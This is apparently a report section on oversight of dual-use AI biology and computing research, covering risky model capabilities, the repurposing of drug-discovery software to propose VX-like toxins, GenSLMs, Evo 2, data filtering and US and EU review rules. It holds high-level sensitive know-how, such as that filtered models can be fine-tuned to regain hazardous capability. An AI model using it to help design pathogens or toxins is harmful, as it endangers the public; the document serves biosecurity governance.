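In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues took each risky experiment named in the US government's May 2024 policy and asked what an AI model would have to do to help bring about the same result.

Nine entries on Pannu and colleagues' list come from the policy's definition of dual-use research of concern. They include making a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, changing which species it infects, helping it evade immunity, treatment or diagnostic tests, and making a toxin more poisonous. Four more entries concern pathogens that could start a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues would test models for these four first because a contagious disease, unlike a toxin, can keep spreading after its release.

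The AI capability is usually the ability to predict or design the change in question, but a few entries concern data. For example, the list includes a laboratory method that measures dangerous traits in thousands of virus samples, because someone could train a model on the measurements. A computing project might therefore deserve attention even if it trained no model.

The list describes capabilities rather than naming particular viruses or bacteria. Pannu and colleagues argue that lists of named pathogens are easy to follow but give false reassurance, since biologists now combine parts of many organisms. A reviewer at a supercomputing centre would have to consider what the finished model could do, because searching a proposal for a word like "smallpox" would not be enough.

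When the list appeared in May 2025, Pannu and colleagues judged that researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. That example is close to what the hypothetical virus research group wants its model to predict.

Reviewers could often foresee a model's capability before anyone built it. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out that many biological models have one narrow purpose, which their developers know from the start. Their example is EVEScape, whose developers set out to predict which viral mutations escape immunity. Hanke and colleagues argue that developers should assume they will succeed and judge the risk on that basis. The training data are another clue, because these models do worse on tasks far from anything in their data. An honest proposal would normally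 mention both the purpose and the data.

This works less well for general-purpose models, whose uses are harder to predict. Hanke and colleagues also consider a model riskier if it works across many pathogens, outperforms what is already available, or is free for anyone to download and modify. They expect only a small fraction of biological models to need a full review.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery program

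Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to propose new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to give a talk on how such software could be misused. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues tried misusing it themselves and published the result in 2022.

Ekins reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that his team's software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any of those weapons. The team used its own server, which Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* identifies as a 2015 Mac.

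Nobody made or tested the molecules, so the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect drug-design software, but not that these particular molecules are poisonous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, makes this distinction clearly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what looked possible in theory might not work in practice.

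If the company had applied for public computing time for its ordinary work, an honest proposal would have described treatments for diseases of the nervous system and toxicity prediction as a way to avoid toxic drugs. It would not have mentioned weapons, a thought that Ekins and his co-authors wrote "had never previously struck us", even though they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

A proposal for the demonstration itself would have had to mention the hazard, but the team could run it overnight without applying to anyone. Outsiders checked the work only at the publication stage, when the Swiss laboratory reviewed the article before submission and the journal's editor and reviewers removed some details.

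### Virus variants on public machines

The closest real counterpart to the invented virus model is GenSLMs (genome-scale language models), which ran on public supercomputers. A team led by Arvind Ramanathan of Argonne National Laboratory introduced these models in 2022. They learn patterns in genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text.

*GenSLMs* reports that the team first trained the models on more than 110 million gene sequences from bacteria and similar organisms. The team then trained one of them further on 1.5 million genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. According to HPCwire's *Gordon Bell Special Prize Goes to LLM-Based Covid Variant Prediction* (2022), the model pointed to two later variants, Delta and Omicron, when given sequences from only the pandemic's first year.

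Two of the three main supercomputers, Polaris at Argonne and Perlmutter at the NERSC computing centre in California, belonged to the Department of Energy. The third, Selene, belonged to the chip company Nvidia. The team puts the computing for its training runs at 1.63 zettaflops. If that means total arithmetic operations, the runs took about 1.6 × 10²¹, a modest number for machines of this size.

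An honest proposal would have promised faster warning of dangerous variants. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne-led team wins Gordon Bell Special Prize for HPC-Based COVID-19 Research* describes the aim as identifying and classifying new variants of SARS-CoV-2 "and other pandemic-causing viruses". NVIDIA's *Gen AI for the Genome* adds that the model may help scientists work out how a strain evades the human immune system, and that they could later fine-tune it on other viruses or bacteria. A merit reviewer would count all of this in the project's favour.

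A biosecurity reviewer would see a capability close to one on the list. Recognising a dangerous variant and designing one are different but overlapping skills. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which variants will evade existing vaccines, so that companies can prepare new ones. The test that shows vaccine developers how well the model works would show an attacker the same thing. There is no sign that anyone has misused GenSLMs, and Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, knew of no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with any such tool.

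Ramanathan's group then began a larger project. The project used up an initial allocation of 50,000 node-hours on Polaris in the first three months of 2024 and continued on Frontier with a director's discretionary award, according to insideHPC's *Exascale* (2025). INCITE's panels do not review those awards, so they would not have reviewed this stage of the work.

Researchers have also found other uses for the original models, which have between 25 million and 25 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Sequence-based generative AI design of versatile tryptophan synthases* (2026) describes fine-tuning the smallest model on 30,000 gene sequences to design new enzymes. This use is benign, but a 2022 proposal about coronavirus variants could hardly have mentioned it, and a reviewer would find a harmful use just as hard to foresee.

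### The fast review of pandemic projects

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave pandemic researchers computing time much faster than the usual calls for proposals did. The White House, the Department of Energy and IBM launched it in March 2020, and government laboratories, universities and companies contributed time on their machines. Applicants submitted a few pages through XSEDE's website. Experts reviewed the proposals within days, and the consortium matched each approved project to a suitable machine.

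The criteria in its call for proposals were the likely benefit to the COVID-19 response, the feasibility of the approach, the need for supercomputing, the team's experience and the amount of computing required. Misuse was not among them. Reviewers may still have discussed misuse informally, though they had little reason to for much of the research, such as searching for drugs or modelling hospital demand.

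The amount of computing varied greatly between projects, and the risks that an honest applicant would have described also varied greatly. A team studying how mutations help the virus bind to human cells would have explained why this mattered for vaccines and antibodies. Reviewers were looking for that benefit, and they had only a few days and a few pages in which to consider anything else.

### A general model of DNA

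Evo 2 took far more computing to train than GenSLMs. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, announced it in February 2025 as a general model of DNA from all forms of life. It has 40 billion parameters, and its training data cover more than 128,000 genomes and 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, which gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

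The Arc Institute says it trained the model for several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips through a commercial cloud service, so it did not need a public allocation.

An honest proposal for Evo 2 would have listed many uses in medicine and basic biology, such as finding mutations that cause disease, and none would have indicated a particular hazard. The description of the training data would have been more informative, because the developers left out some viral sequences as a precaution. Hanke and colleagues report that such filtering made Evo 2 and similar models worse at tasks relevant to misuse while preserving their general performance.

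More detailed evidence comes from ESM3, a protein model made by EvolutionaryScale. Its developers compared a version trained without viral sequences of concern with one that included them. The filtered version was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but lost little performance on other proteins, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that filtering also made the model less useful to people who study viruses or develop vaccines.

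Filtering can also be undone if the developers publish the model's parameters, because others can then fine-tune the model on the missing data. Hanke and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers regained filtered capabilities by fine-tuning or other means. So a proposal that promises to leave out viral data deserves some credit, but a reviewer would also need to know how the team plans to release the model.

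Developers have to filter data before they train a model on it. Reviewers see a computing proposal before training begins, while a journal editor sees the work afterward. A reviewer who asked why the training data included human viruses could therefore still change what the model learned.

### Breaking encryption keys

The capabilities list would not help with a hazard outside biology, such as breaking encryption. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers measure progress on this problem by factoring published challenge numbers that are not used to protect any data.

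In February 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with an open-source program called CADO-NFS. The computation took about 2,700 core-years, or 24 million core-hours. On a machine with 128 cores per node, such as Vega, that is about 185,000 node-hours, which would fit within a single large allocation.

An honest proposal would have said that the project would measure how much computing it takes to break RSA, so that people know when to replace old keys. Such security research is standard and useful, but any improvement to the software would also help an attacker against 1,024-bit keys. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the fastest known method on ordinary computers, so a faster program could make a big difference.

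The US definition of dual-use research of concern covers only life science, so a computing programme that copied it into its call for proposals would have no reason to flag a project that put cryptographic keys at risk, however many there were. A company with enough computers of its own could do the same work without applying to a public programme.

### Whether dangerous work needs a large allocation

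These cases are relevant to a disagreement about whether controlling access to large amounts of computing would do much to prevent misuse. Converting operations into node-hours makes the cases easier to compare with allocations. A Frontier node can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used to train AI. If a training run achieves 30 percent of that, one node-hour provides about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The estimates in the table use this assumption and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

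| Project | Operations | Frontier node-hours | Machine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-molecule study | Under six hours on one computer | Less than 1 | The company's own |
| RoseTTAFold, a protein-structure model | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 220 | Eight graphics chips (GPUs) |
| GenSLMs, 2022 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,000 | Polaris, Perlmutter and Selene |
| Ramanathan's later project, first three months of 2024 | About 7 × 10²² | 40,000 | Polaris |
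| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 million | Commercial cloud |

Moulange and colleagues argue that controls on computing are unlikely to work for most biological tools, because the tools are too small. RoseTTAFold was trained for four weeks on eight GPUs, which they estimated would cost about $10,000 to rent in 2023. A research group with an ordinary grant could afford that, as could a malicious group with modest funds. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* similarly warns that reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing may do little about biological tools.

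More recent figures support them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026, covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. It has estimates of training computation for only a small subset of these, ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The smallest training run would take one GPU about a day, and the largest is about 100 times smaller than those for leading general-purpose AI. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of good data limits progress in biology more than a lack of computing does, and that computing may matter even less for misuse.

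Many developers also avoid most of the work by starting from someone else's model. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. Fine-tuning a model on a thousandth as much data as it was first trained on takes roughly a thousandth as much computing, so someone could adapt even a very large published model without a large allocation.

The argument for monitoring large training runs is based on models like Evo 2. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended extra scrutiny for biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and for any model with capabilities of concern or highly sensitive training data. It observed in 2024 that the models approaching this threshold could all generate designs for proteins or genomes. A 2023 executive order had already required developers to report models above the same threshold that were trained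 mainly on biological sequences. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, as Pannu and colleagues note.

On Frontier, 10²³ operations would take about 60,000 node-hours, a small fraction of a typical INCITE award. A model the size of Evo 2 would take about 1.3 million node-hours, slightly more than the Frontier share of Hagen's award for nuclear physics. Epoch AI puts the cost of a training run of 10²⁴ operations in the high millions of dollars. Universities produce most published biological models, but few university groups can afford such a run. For the rest, building such a model could depend on getting a public allocation or a corporate partner.

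The two sides are partly talking about different people. An attacker who wants to use or adapt a published model can rent a few GPUs and will never appear before a review panel. The scientists who first train a very large model may need a public supercomputer, and their choices about data and release affect everyone who later uses the model. A dual-use screen on large allocations could therefore influence a few important models, even though it would miss most ways of misusing them.

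Any size limit would also need regular revision. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expected better chips and algorithms to reduce the computing needed for a given capability within a few years. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* shows that training computation rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that.

Public machines can serve small projects as well as large ones. The hypothetical virus group asked for 800,000 node-hours a year, but GenSLMs needed the equivalent of only about 1,000. A model the size of RoseTTAFold would need about 220. EuroHPC JU requires only a technical check before giving teams a few hundred node-hours to test their code, which would be enough for such a model.

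## Research oversight rules and reliance on the funder's review

In the United States, funders' and universities' checks for possible misuse mostly do not cover research done entirely on a computer. Calls for computing proposals lack dual-use criteria. This would be a sensible division of labour if the earlier checks did cover such research, since teams that apply for computing time often already have a grant and a university that answers for their work.

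### US policy from 2012 to 2025

Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), federal agencies began to look regularly for dual-use research of concern in work they funded or carried out with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy gave similar duties to universities and other institutions that receive federal money for life science. The government released it on 24 September 2014 and allowed a year to prepare (Federal Register, 2014).

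Both policies covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness office. Institutions could choose to examine other research, but without federal oversight. The coronavirus that causes COVID-19 was not among the 15 agents, so the policies would not have covered the GenSLMs team's 2022 work on it even if the team had grown the virus in a laboratory.

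The May 2024 policy was broader, but it covered computational research only in a section of voluntary guidance. In that section, the U.S. government encouraged institutions to oversee any computational work, whoever paid for it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a potential pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. An institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results responsibly. The hypothetical virus group's project needs this kind of review, but its university could have skipped it without breaking any rule.

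The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. Accounts of the order's effect differ slightly. The National Academies' workshop proceedings call the policy "now rescinded", while ASPR wrote that agencies would revise or replace it. The difference hardly matters for computational work, because the guidance on such work was voluntary.

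The order was mainly about "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping a virus spread. On 7 May, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June, NIH told grant holders to search all their projects, including unfunded collaborations, for such research, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*.

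### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than 14 months after the order. It replaces dual-use research of concern with dangerous gain-of-function research as the main category. Work on a biological agent falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and it aims to cause, causes or runs a substantial risk of causing one of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects and making vaccines less effective against it.

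Federal agencies may not fund this research. They may fund research that could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after an independent federal board has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the full definition.

Before applying for federal money, principal investigators must attest in writing whether their project falls into either category. A university official certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks the attestation. If the investigator thinks the project may qualify, a university committee with at least five life-science experts helps analyse its risks and benefits. The federal board includes specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can share information with it. The board may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. Investigators who deliberately give a false answer can lose their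 funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

This is a far stronger screen for laboratory work than any computing programme's merit review. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person that the US government considers a security risk. The exemption explicitly covers using software to design new forms of biological agents. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to use the results to create or modify a dangerous agent.

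Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to draw a clear line between high-risk research and purely technological studies. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy does not task the group with reviewing individual projects.

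The virus group would probably still have to complete an attestation, because the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. The group could truthfully answer no, since gain-of-function research requires a biological agent, such as a microorganism or a component of one, and the group has nothing but published data and a model. A cautious investigator might hesitate, because investigators are supposed to consider "informational" risks and the policy includes an information hazard (harm from the spread of knowledge) among the possible consequences. But the exemption for computational work would easily resolve that worry.

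The 2026 policy also drops the 2024 guidance that encouraged universities to review computational models. The policy covers only biological agents and toxins of biological origin, so it would not apply to software that proposes new nerve agents or breaks encryption keys faster.

Much of the new system was not yet in place in late 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the federal board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed NIH's requirements as pending and potentially dangerous projects as paused until NIH sets them.

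### The argument for checking at the laboratory

Speakers at the National Academies' April 2025 workshop disagreed about how much the computational stage matters. *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), a chapter of the proceedings, reports their individual views, not a joint finding.

Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology made the best case for focusing on laboratories. She said that AI designs are only hypotheses on a computer, and become a concern as biological agents "only when they are transferred into the physical world". She added that AI tools could not yet do anything as complex as making a highly transmissible virus, because the necessary data do not exist. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University agreed that large gaps in knowledge limit anyone's ability to predict or produce a new lethal virus. On this view, a check at the laboratory can still stop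 a dangerous design in time.

That works if the rules cover the laboratory that makes the agent. If the virus group publishes its model, another laboratory could test the predictions years later, in another country and without American money. The group's university and funder would have no say in those experiments.

Some computational work could also be misused without anyone making a biological agent. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory described EpiCast, which simulates how a respiratory disease spreads through a population of interacting individuals. Such models helped decision-makers during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly by simulating how interventions could fail. Del Valle warned that these capabilities could be misused, especially since most journals require researchers to release their models or code. A rule about research with biological agents would not cover a simulation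 like this at any stage.

The workshop set no threshold for when computational research becomes a concern. Gronvall said that people have generally judged case by case, because it is nearly impossible to predict how well a design will work in the laboratory or how an attacker might use it. One participant suggested that a model able to design a new pathogen accurately should be shown to experts before publication.

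Journals also cannot be relied on to catch risky work that earlier reviews miss. Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors consult several experts on borderline papers but "don't really have a good general solution". The workshop focused on how researchers share results, so it offers less guidance on screening a project before it starts.

### Horizon Europe's questions about misuse

The EU's Horizon Europe programme has a broader check. Under the 2021 regulation that established the programme, applicants assess the ethical issues their project raises. The European Commission or another funding body then screens the proposals, sends those with serious or complex issues for a fuller ethics assessment, and can reject a project it finds unacceptable.

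The standard application form covers misuse in a separate security section. Applicants state whether others could misuse their results, whether the work could provide knowledge, materials or technology for crime or terrorism, and whether it could lead to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Specialists can examine proposals that raise security issues.

These questions apply to computer models as much as to laboratory experiments, and to fields other than biology. A careful applicant could answer yes for the virus model, a program that generates toxic molecules or a tool that finds weaknesses in software. But the answer depends on the applicant's judgement, and a team with a good purpose may not have thought about misuse at all, as Ekins and his colleagues admitted about their drug-discovery work.

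EuroHPC JU's published access procedure does not include this appraisal. Horizon Europe's rules apply to projects that the programme funds, whereas an access award provides computing time. EuroHPC JU makes these awards after a technical check and its own peer review. A team with a Horizon Europe grant will have answered the misuse questions when it applied for the grant, perhaps years earlier, but a team with national funding or none may never have answered them. EuroHPC JU's experts score both teams on the same three criteria, which do not include the result of any earlier ethics or security check.

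### How ACCESS and NCAR rely on funders

Some American computing programmes have a formal rule against reviewing the science twice. ACCESS, for example, does not review the "intellectual component" of a request supported by a merit-reviewed grant. Its reviewers check that the request fits the grant's objectives and scale, and that the grant pays for enough people to do the work.

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds, goes further for large requests from university researchers. The review criteria in NSF NCAR's *CHAP* require applicants to have NSF support for their research already and to state its scientific impact briefly. The allocations panel concentrates on the computing plan and does not reconsider the research's merit or approach. It can delay a request until the team has dealt with serious concerns about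 the plan, or with methods so inefficient that they waste public resources.

NCAR's rule is fairly safe because it relies on a single known funder's review, and NCAR accepts only work in Earth system science and related fields, where few projects would raise biosecurity concerns. ACCESS accepts research from any field, with funding from any source, so it may rely on funders whose checks it knows nothing about.

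Both rules concern scientific quality and don't mention misuse. ACCESS skips its own scientific review if the grant has already gone through merit review. A grant from a charity with an excellent scientific panel that doesn't ask about misuse would meet that condition just as well as an NIH grant.

### One project from grant to allocation

Suppose the virus group applies to NIH for a five-year grant once the 2026 policy is fully in force. The principal investigator attests that the project is not gain-of-function research, and the university certifies the application. NIH checks the attestation and has no obvious reason to disagree, because the work is purely computational. The federal board might audit the attestation, but it can audit at most a quarter of negative attestations a year. NIH's scientific reviewers like the project, and the group gets its grant.

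In the second year the group asks ACCESS for 800,000 node-hours. The panel confirms that the request fits the group's merit-reviewed grant. The group then trains its model and publishes the predictions. The attestation was the only required step at which anyone considered the hazard, and it concerned work with biological agents.

If the grant proposal also included making some of the predicted variants to test whether they escape immunity, the investigator would probably have to declare potential gain-of-function research. The university committee would assess its risks, and the federal board would review it before NIH could fund it. The plan for reducing the risks could include limits on sharing information, so the board might also consider whether the group should publish its full list of variants. ACCESS could reasonably rely on a review like that. But the model and the list would be just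 as useful to an attacker if the group did no laboratory experiments.

The group may also change its plans after receiving the grant. If it adds a second virus in the third year, the investigator must tell NIH that the research aims have changed and halt any work that becomes potential gain-of-function research. A purely computational change would probably not require a halt. ACCESS would compare a new request with the grant's objectives, and a grant to "predict viral evolution" would cover both viruses. The leader of an ACCESS project also need not lead the grant, so the scientist who plans the computing may not have signed the attestation.

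NIH and the university committee would not normally see the computing plan. ACCESS shares requests only with the project's leaders, eligible reviewers, its own staff, the computing centres and NSF, unless the investigator permits wider disclosure. It publishes the title and abstract of each award, but these may omit details relevant to dual-use risk.

Projects with other kinds of funding go through different checks before they reach ACCESS. The table applies if the 2026 policy is fully in force and the request is large enough for ACCESS to review closely.

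| Project | Hazard check before the allocation | ACCESS's review of the science |
|---|---|---|
| Federal grant, with plans to make a potentially dangerous agent | Investigator, university committee, funding agency and federal board | Fit with the grant only |
| Federal grant, purely computational | Investigator's attestation, which the agency checks | Fit with the grant only |
| Private grant to a university with federal life-science funding | University compares the work with the policy's definitions | Fit with the grant, if it had merit review |
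| Unfunded work at the same university | The same comparison by the university | Intellectual merit |
| Company with no federal research funding | Voluntary | Intellectual merit, and whether the work will be open |
| Foreign grant to a US university team | The university's comparison, plus any check by the foreign funder | Fit with the grant, if it had merit review |

ACCESS reviewers examine the science most closely when a project has no merit-reviewed grant. In these cases, they apply NSF's criteria for intellectual merit, which concern how far the work could advance knowledge. A reviewer who reads the whole scientific case is more likely to notice a hazard than one who only checks it against a grant, but is not instructed to look for hazards.

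Private research has the weakest coverage because the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government has left further rules for privately funded work to a group of agencies, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

Foreign involvement gets more scrutiny, but the checks mainly concern who is taking part. The policy bars federal funding for life-science research that involves entities of concern, even if the work is purely computational. ACCESS requires substantial intellectual participation by US researchers in any project with a foreign component, and excludes collaborators who appear on several US government lists. A team with acceptable members could pass these checks regardless of what its model can do.

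The policy also leaves unclear whether free computing time counts as federal funding. The government defines an award as "the provision of funds", which seems to exclude node-hours. But the policy applies to agencies that "conduct, fund, or support" life-science research, and a large allocation is support in the ordinary sense. If agencies decided that allocations count, INCITE and ACCESS might have to collect attestations from their life-science applicants, although the exemption for computational work would still apply.

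### Whether computing programmes should rely on these checks

ASPR argues that institutions are best placed to oversee dual-use research because they know the work in their own facilities. A university can follow a project from modeling through experiments, while an allocations panel sees only the computing. The planned federal board will have expertise that a panel of computational scientists could not match, and its decisions can affect a team's funding for years.

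A second hazard review would also delay research. The federal board has a target of 90 days, about twice as long as ACCESS takes to decide its largest requests. The two bodies could also reach opposite decisions on the same facts, leaving a team with money for research that it could not run. Researchers already complain about restrictions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that shutting down the broad categories of research covered by the 2026 policy would hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Gronvall blamed obstacles to research for some of the gaps in knowledge about H5N1 bird flu.

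These are good reasons not to repeat a hazard review that has already happened. But purely computational projects have usually not had one, and ACCESS's rule does not distinguish between projects that have and projects that have not. The rule depends on evidence that experts judged the science. A programme that wanted to rely on a funder's hazard review would also need evidence of that review.

Even a conscientious funder may have seen less detail about the research than the computing programme does. In a grant proposal, a team might offer to develop new methods for predicting how viruses change. When it later requests computing time, it has to justify particular calculations, so it is more likely to specify which viruses it will study, how many variants it will test and how much output it will store.

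If the computing programme accepts the funder's decision without its own review, it also loses a second chance to catch hazardous projects that the funder missed.

A defender of reliance could reply that funders should fix the gap by extending their hazard reviews to computational work. That would reach more teams, including those that use a university cluster or rent commercial machines and never apply for a public allocation. It would still miss privately funded companies and much foreign research. The US government considered computational biology in July 2026 but chose to monitor it instead, and the policy requires the next review only within four years.

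## Whether reviewers would recognise a hazard and report it

Most purely computational projects have had no hazard review when they apply for computing time, so merit reviewers may be the first people outside the team who could notice a danger. They would have to spot it in a description of promising science and then decide to report it on a form that does not ask about hazards. There seems to be no published test of how well reviewers of computing proposals do either. The nearest evidence comes from reviewing at journals, research funders, machine-learning conferences and telescopes. Most of it suggests that reviewers would miss many hazards, and that a reviewer who noticed one would often be the only reviewer to do so.

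### Whether panels have the expertise

INCITE, ACCESS and EuroHPC JU choose reviewers for their scientific or computing knowledge, and their descriptions of reviewers do not mention training in biosecurity or weapons. Some reviewers may still have such training, especially those INCITE draws from national laboratories that also do defence research. Whether a panel recognises a hazard therefore depends mostly on what its members happen to know about misuse in their own fields.

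Many life scientists know little about how research can be misused. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at a leading US university, all from laboratories that alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. About 70 percent had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13 percent had received any on deliberate misuse of biological material. Only 7 percent had received any on the risk that someone could use published results to cause harm, which is the danger in the hypothetical virus model. Among students, postdocs and staff, the most common answer was that they had never considered either kind of misuse in connection with their own laboratory.

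Senior scientists, who make up at least half of INCITE's panels, may do better. Greene and colleagues asked participants how often they considered each risk and how often a typical scientist in their field should. For harm from published results, 4 of 6 faculty members considered the risk at least as often as they said a typical scientist should, compared with 4 of 22 other participants. For deliberate misuse, only 1 of 7 faculty members did. These groups are far too small for a reliable estimate.

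The survey covered one university, and 53 percent of the people invited responded. Greene and colleagues think those who did not respond were probably less interested in these risks. Participants also worked with living material, which brings them into contact with safety officers and training courses. A computational biologist who has never worked in a laboratory may have had less exposure to the subject.

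Awareness also depends on speciality. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports from discussions in Switzerland that scientists who worked with harmful pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, already considered biosecurity when they designed experiments. Participants thought awareness was low outside these groups, even among biosafety officers and institute managers. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research in countries including Britain, Australia, Kenya and Ukraine that found little awareness among practising life scientists.

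The virus group's proposal would therefore be most likely to raise concern if one of its reviewers worked on dangerous viruses. A computational biologist who studied cancer genes could judge the model's accuracy just as well and never think about misuse. Chemistry panels could also overlook misuse, since it had not occurred to Ekins and his colleagues.

### What journals and funders have flagged

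Journals and funders that look for dual-use research have flagged very little of it. Rappert (2014) collected their records in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* After adopting dual-use guidelines in 2003, the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason.

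The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, offers a closer comparison because it reviews plans before the work begins. It introduced a misuse check for grant applications in 2005, as did two British public funders. By the end of 2006 it had given three proposals extra security scrutiny and decided that, on balance, none was a concern. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more to its funding committee. Both failed on scientific merit, so the committee never had to refuse a scientifically sound proposal because of its risks.

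The numbers may be so low because very little research is dangerous enough to flag. Rappert doubts that this fully explains them, because the United States had spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work likely to raise concerns. He also points to how people identify and describe security risks, how they weigh those risks against benefits, and a lack of information about what earlier reviews decided.

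Reviewers can also recognise a danger and decide that the benefits outweigh it. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors and security advisers eventually favoured publishing the best-known contested experiments, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox. A count of rejected papers would not include these cases.

Some editors, however, did not know what to look for. David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals and received 155 replies, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. Only 7.7 percent had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use without having heard the term. Another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

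These records probably overstate how readily reviewers for a computing programme would report a hazard, because the Wellcome Trust and the publishers in Rappert's figures had some procedure for raising a concern.

### Ethics flags at machine-learning conferences

In 2021, the review form for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required reviewers to say whether each paper should go to ethics review. The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers to examine the flagged papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reproduces the form.

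Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. In 97 percent of these cases, only one reviewer flagged the paper.

An experiment that year showed that whether a paper was flagged depended largely on who reviewed it. The organisers had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average, so the committees did recognise some of the same problems. But a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13 percent chance of being flagged by the other.

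Late in the process, the organisers also ran keyword searches and found papers that reviewers had failed to flag. Some were on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and others used datasets withdrawn for ethical reasons. Some flags were mistaken, and some reviewers flagged papers only because the authors had presented the results badly. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about a third of cases, and they disagreed about whether there was one in another quarter.

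Later conferences produced more flags. NeurIPS reported flags on 4.37 percent of submissions in 2022 and 3.77 percent in 2023. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) counted 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions to ICLR, another large conference. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They also read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that in most, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

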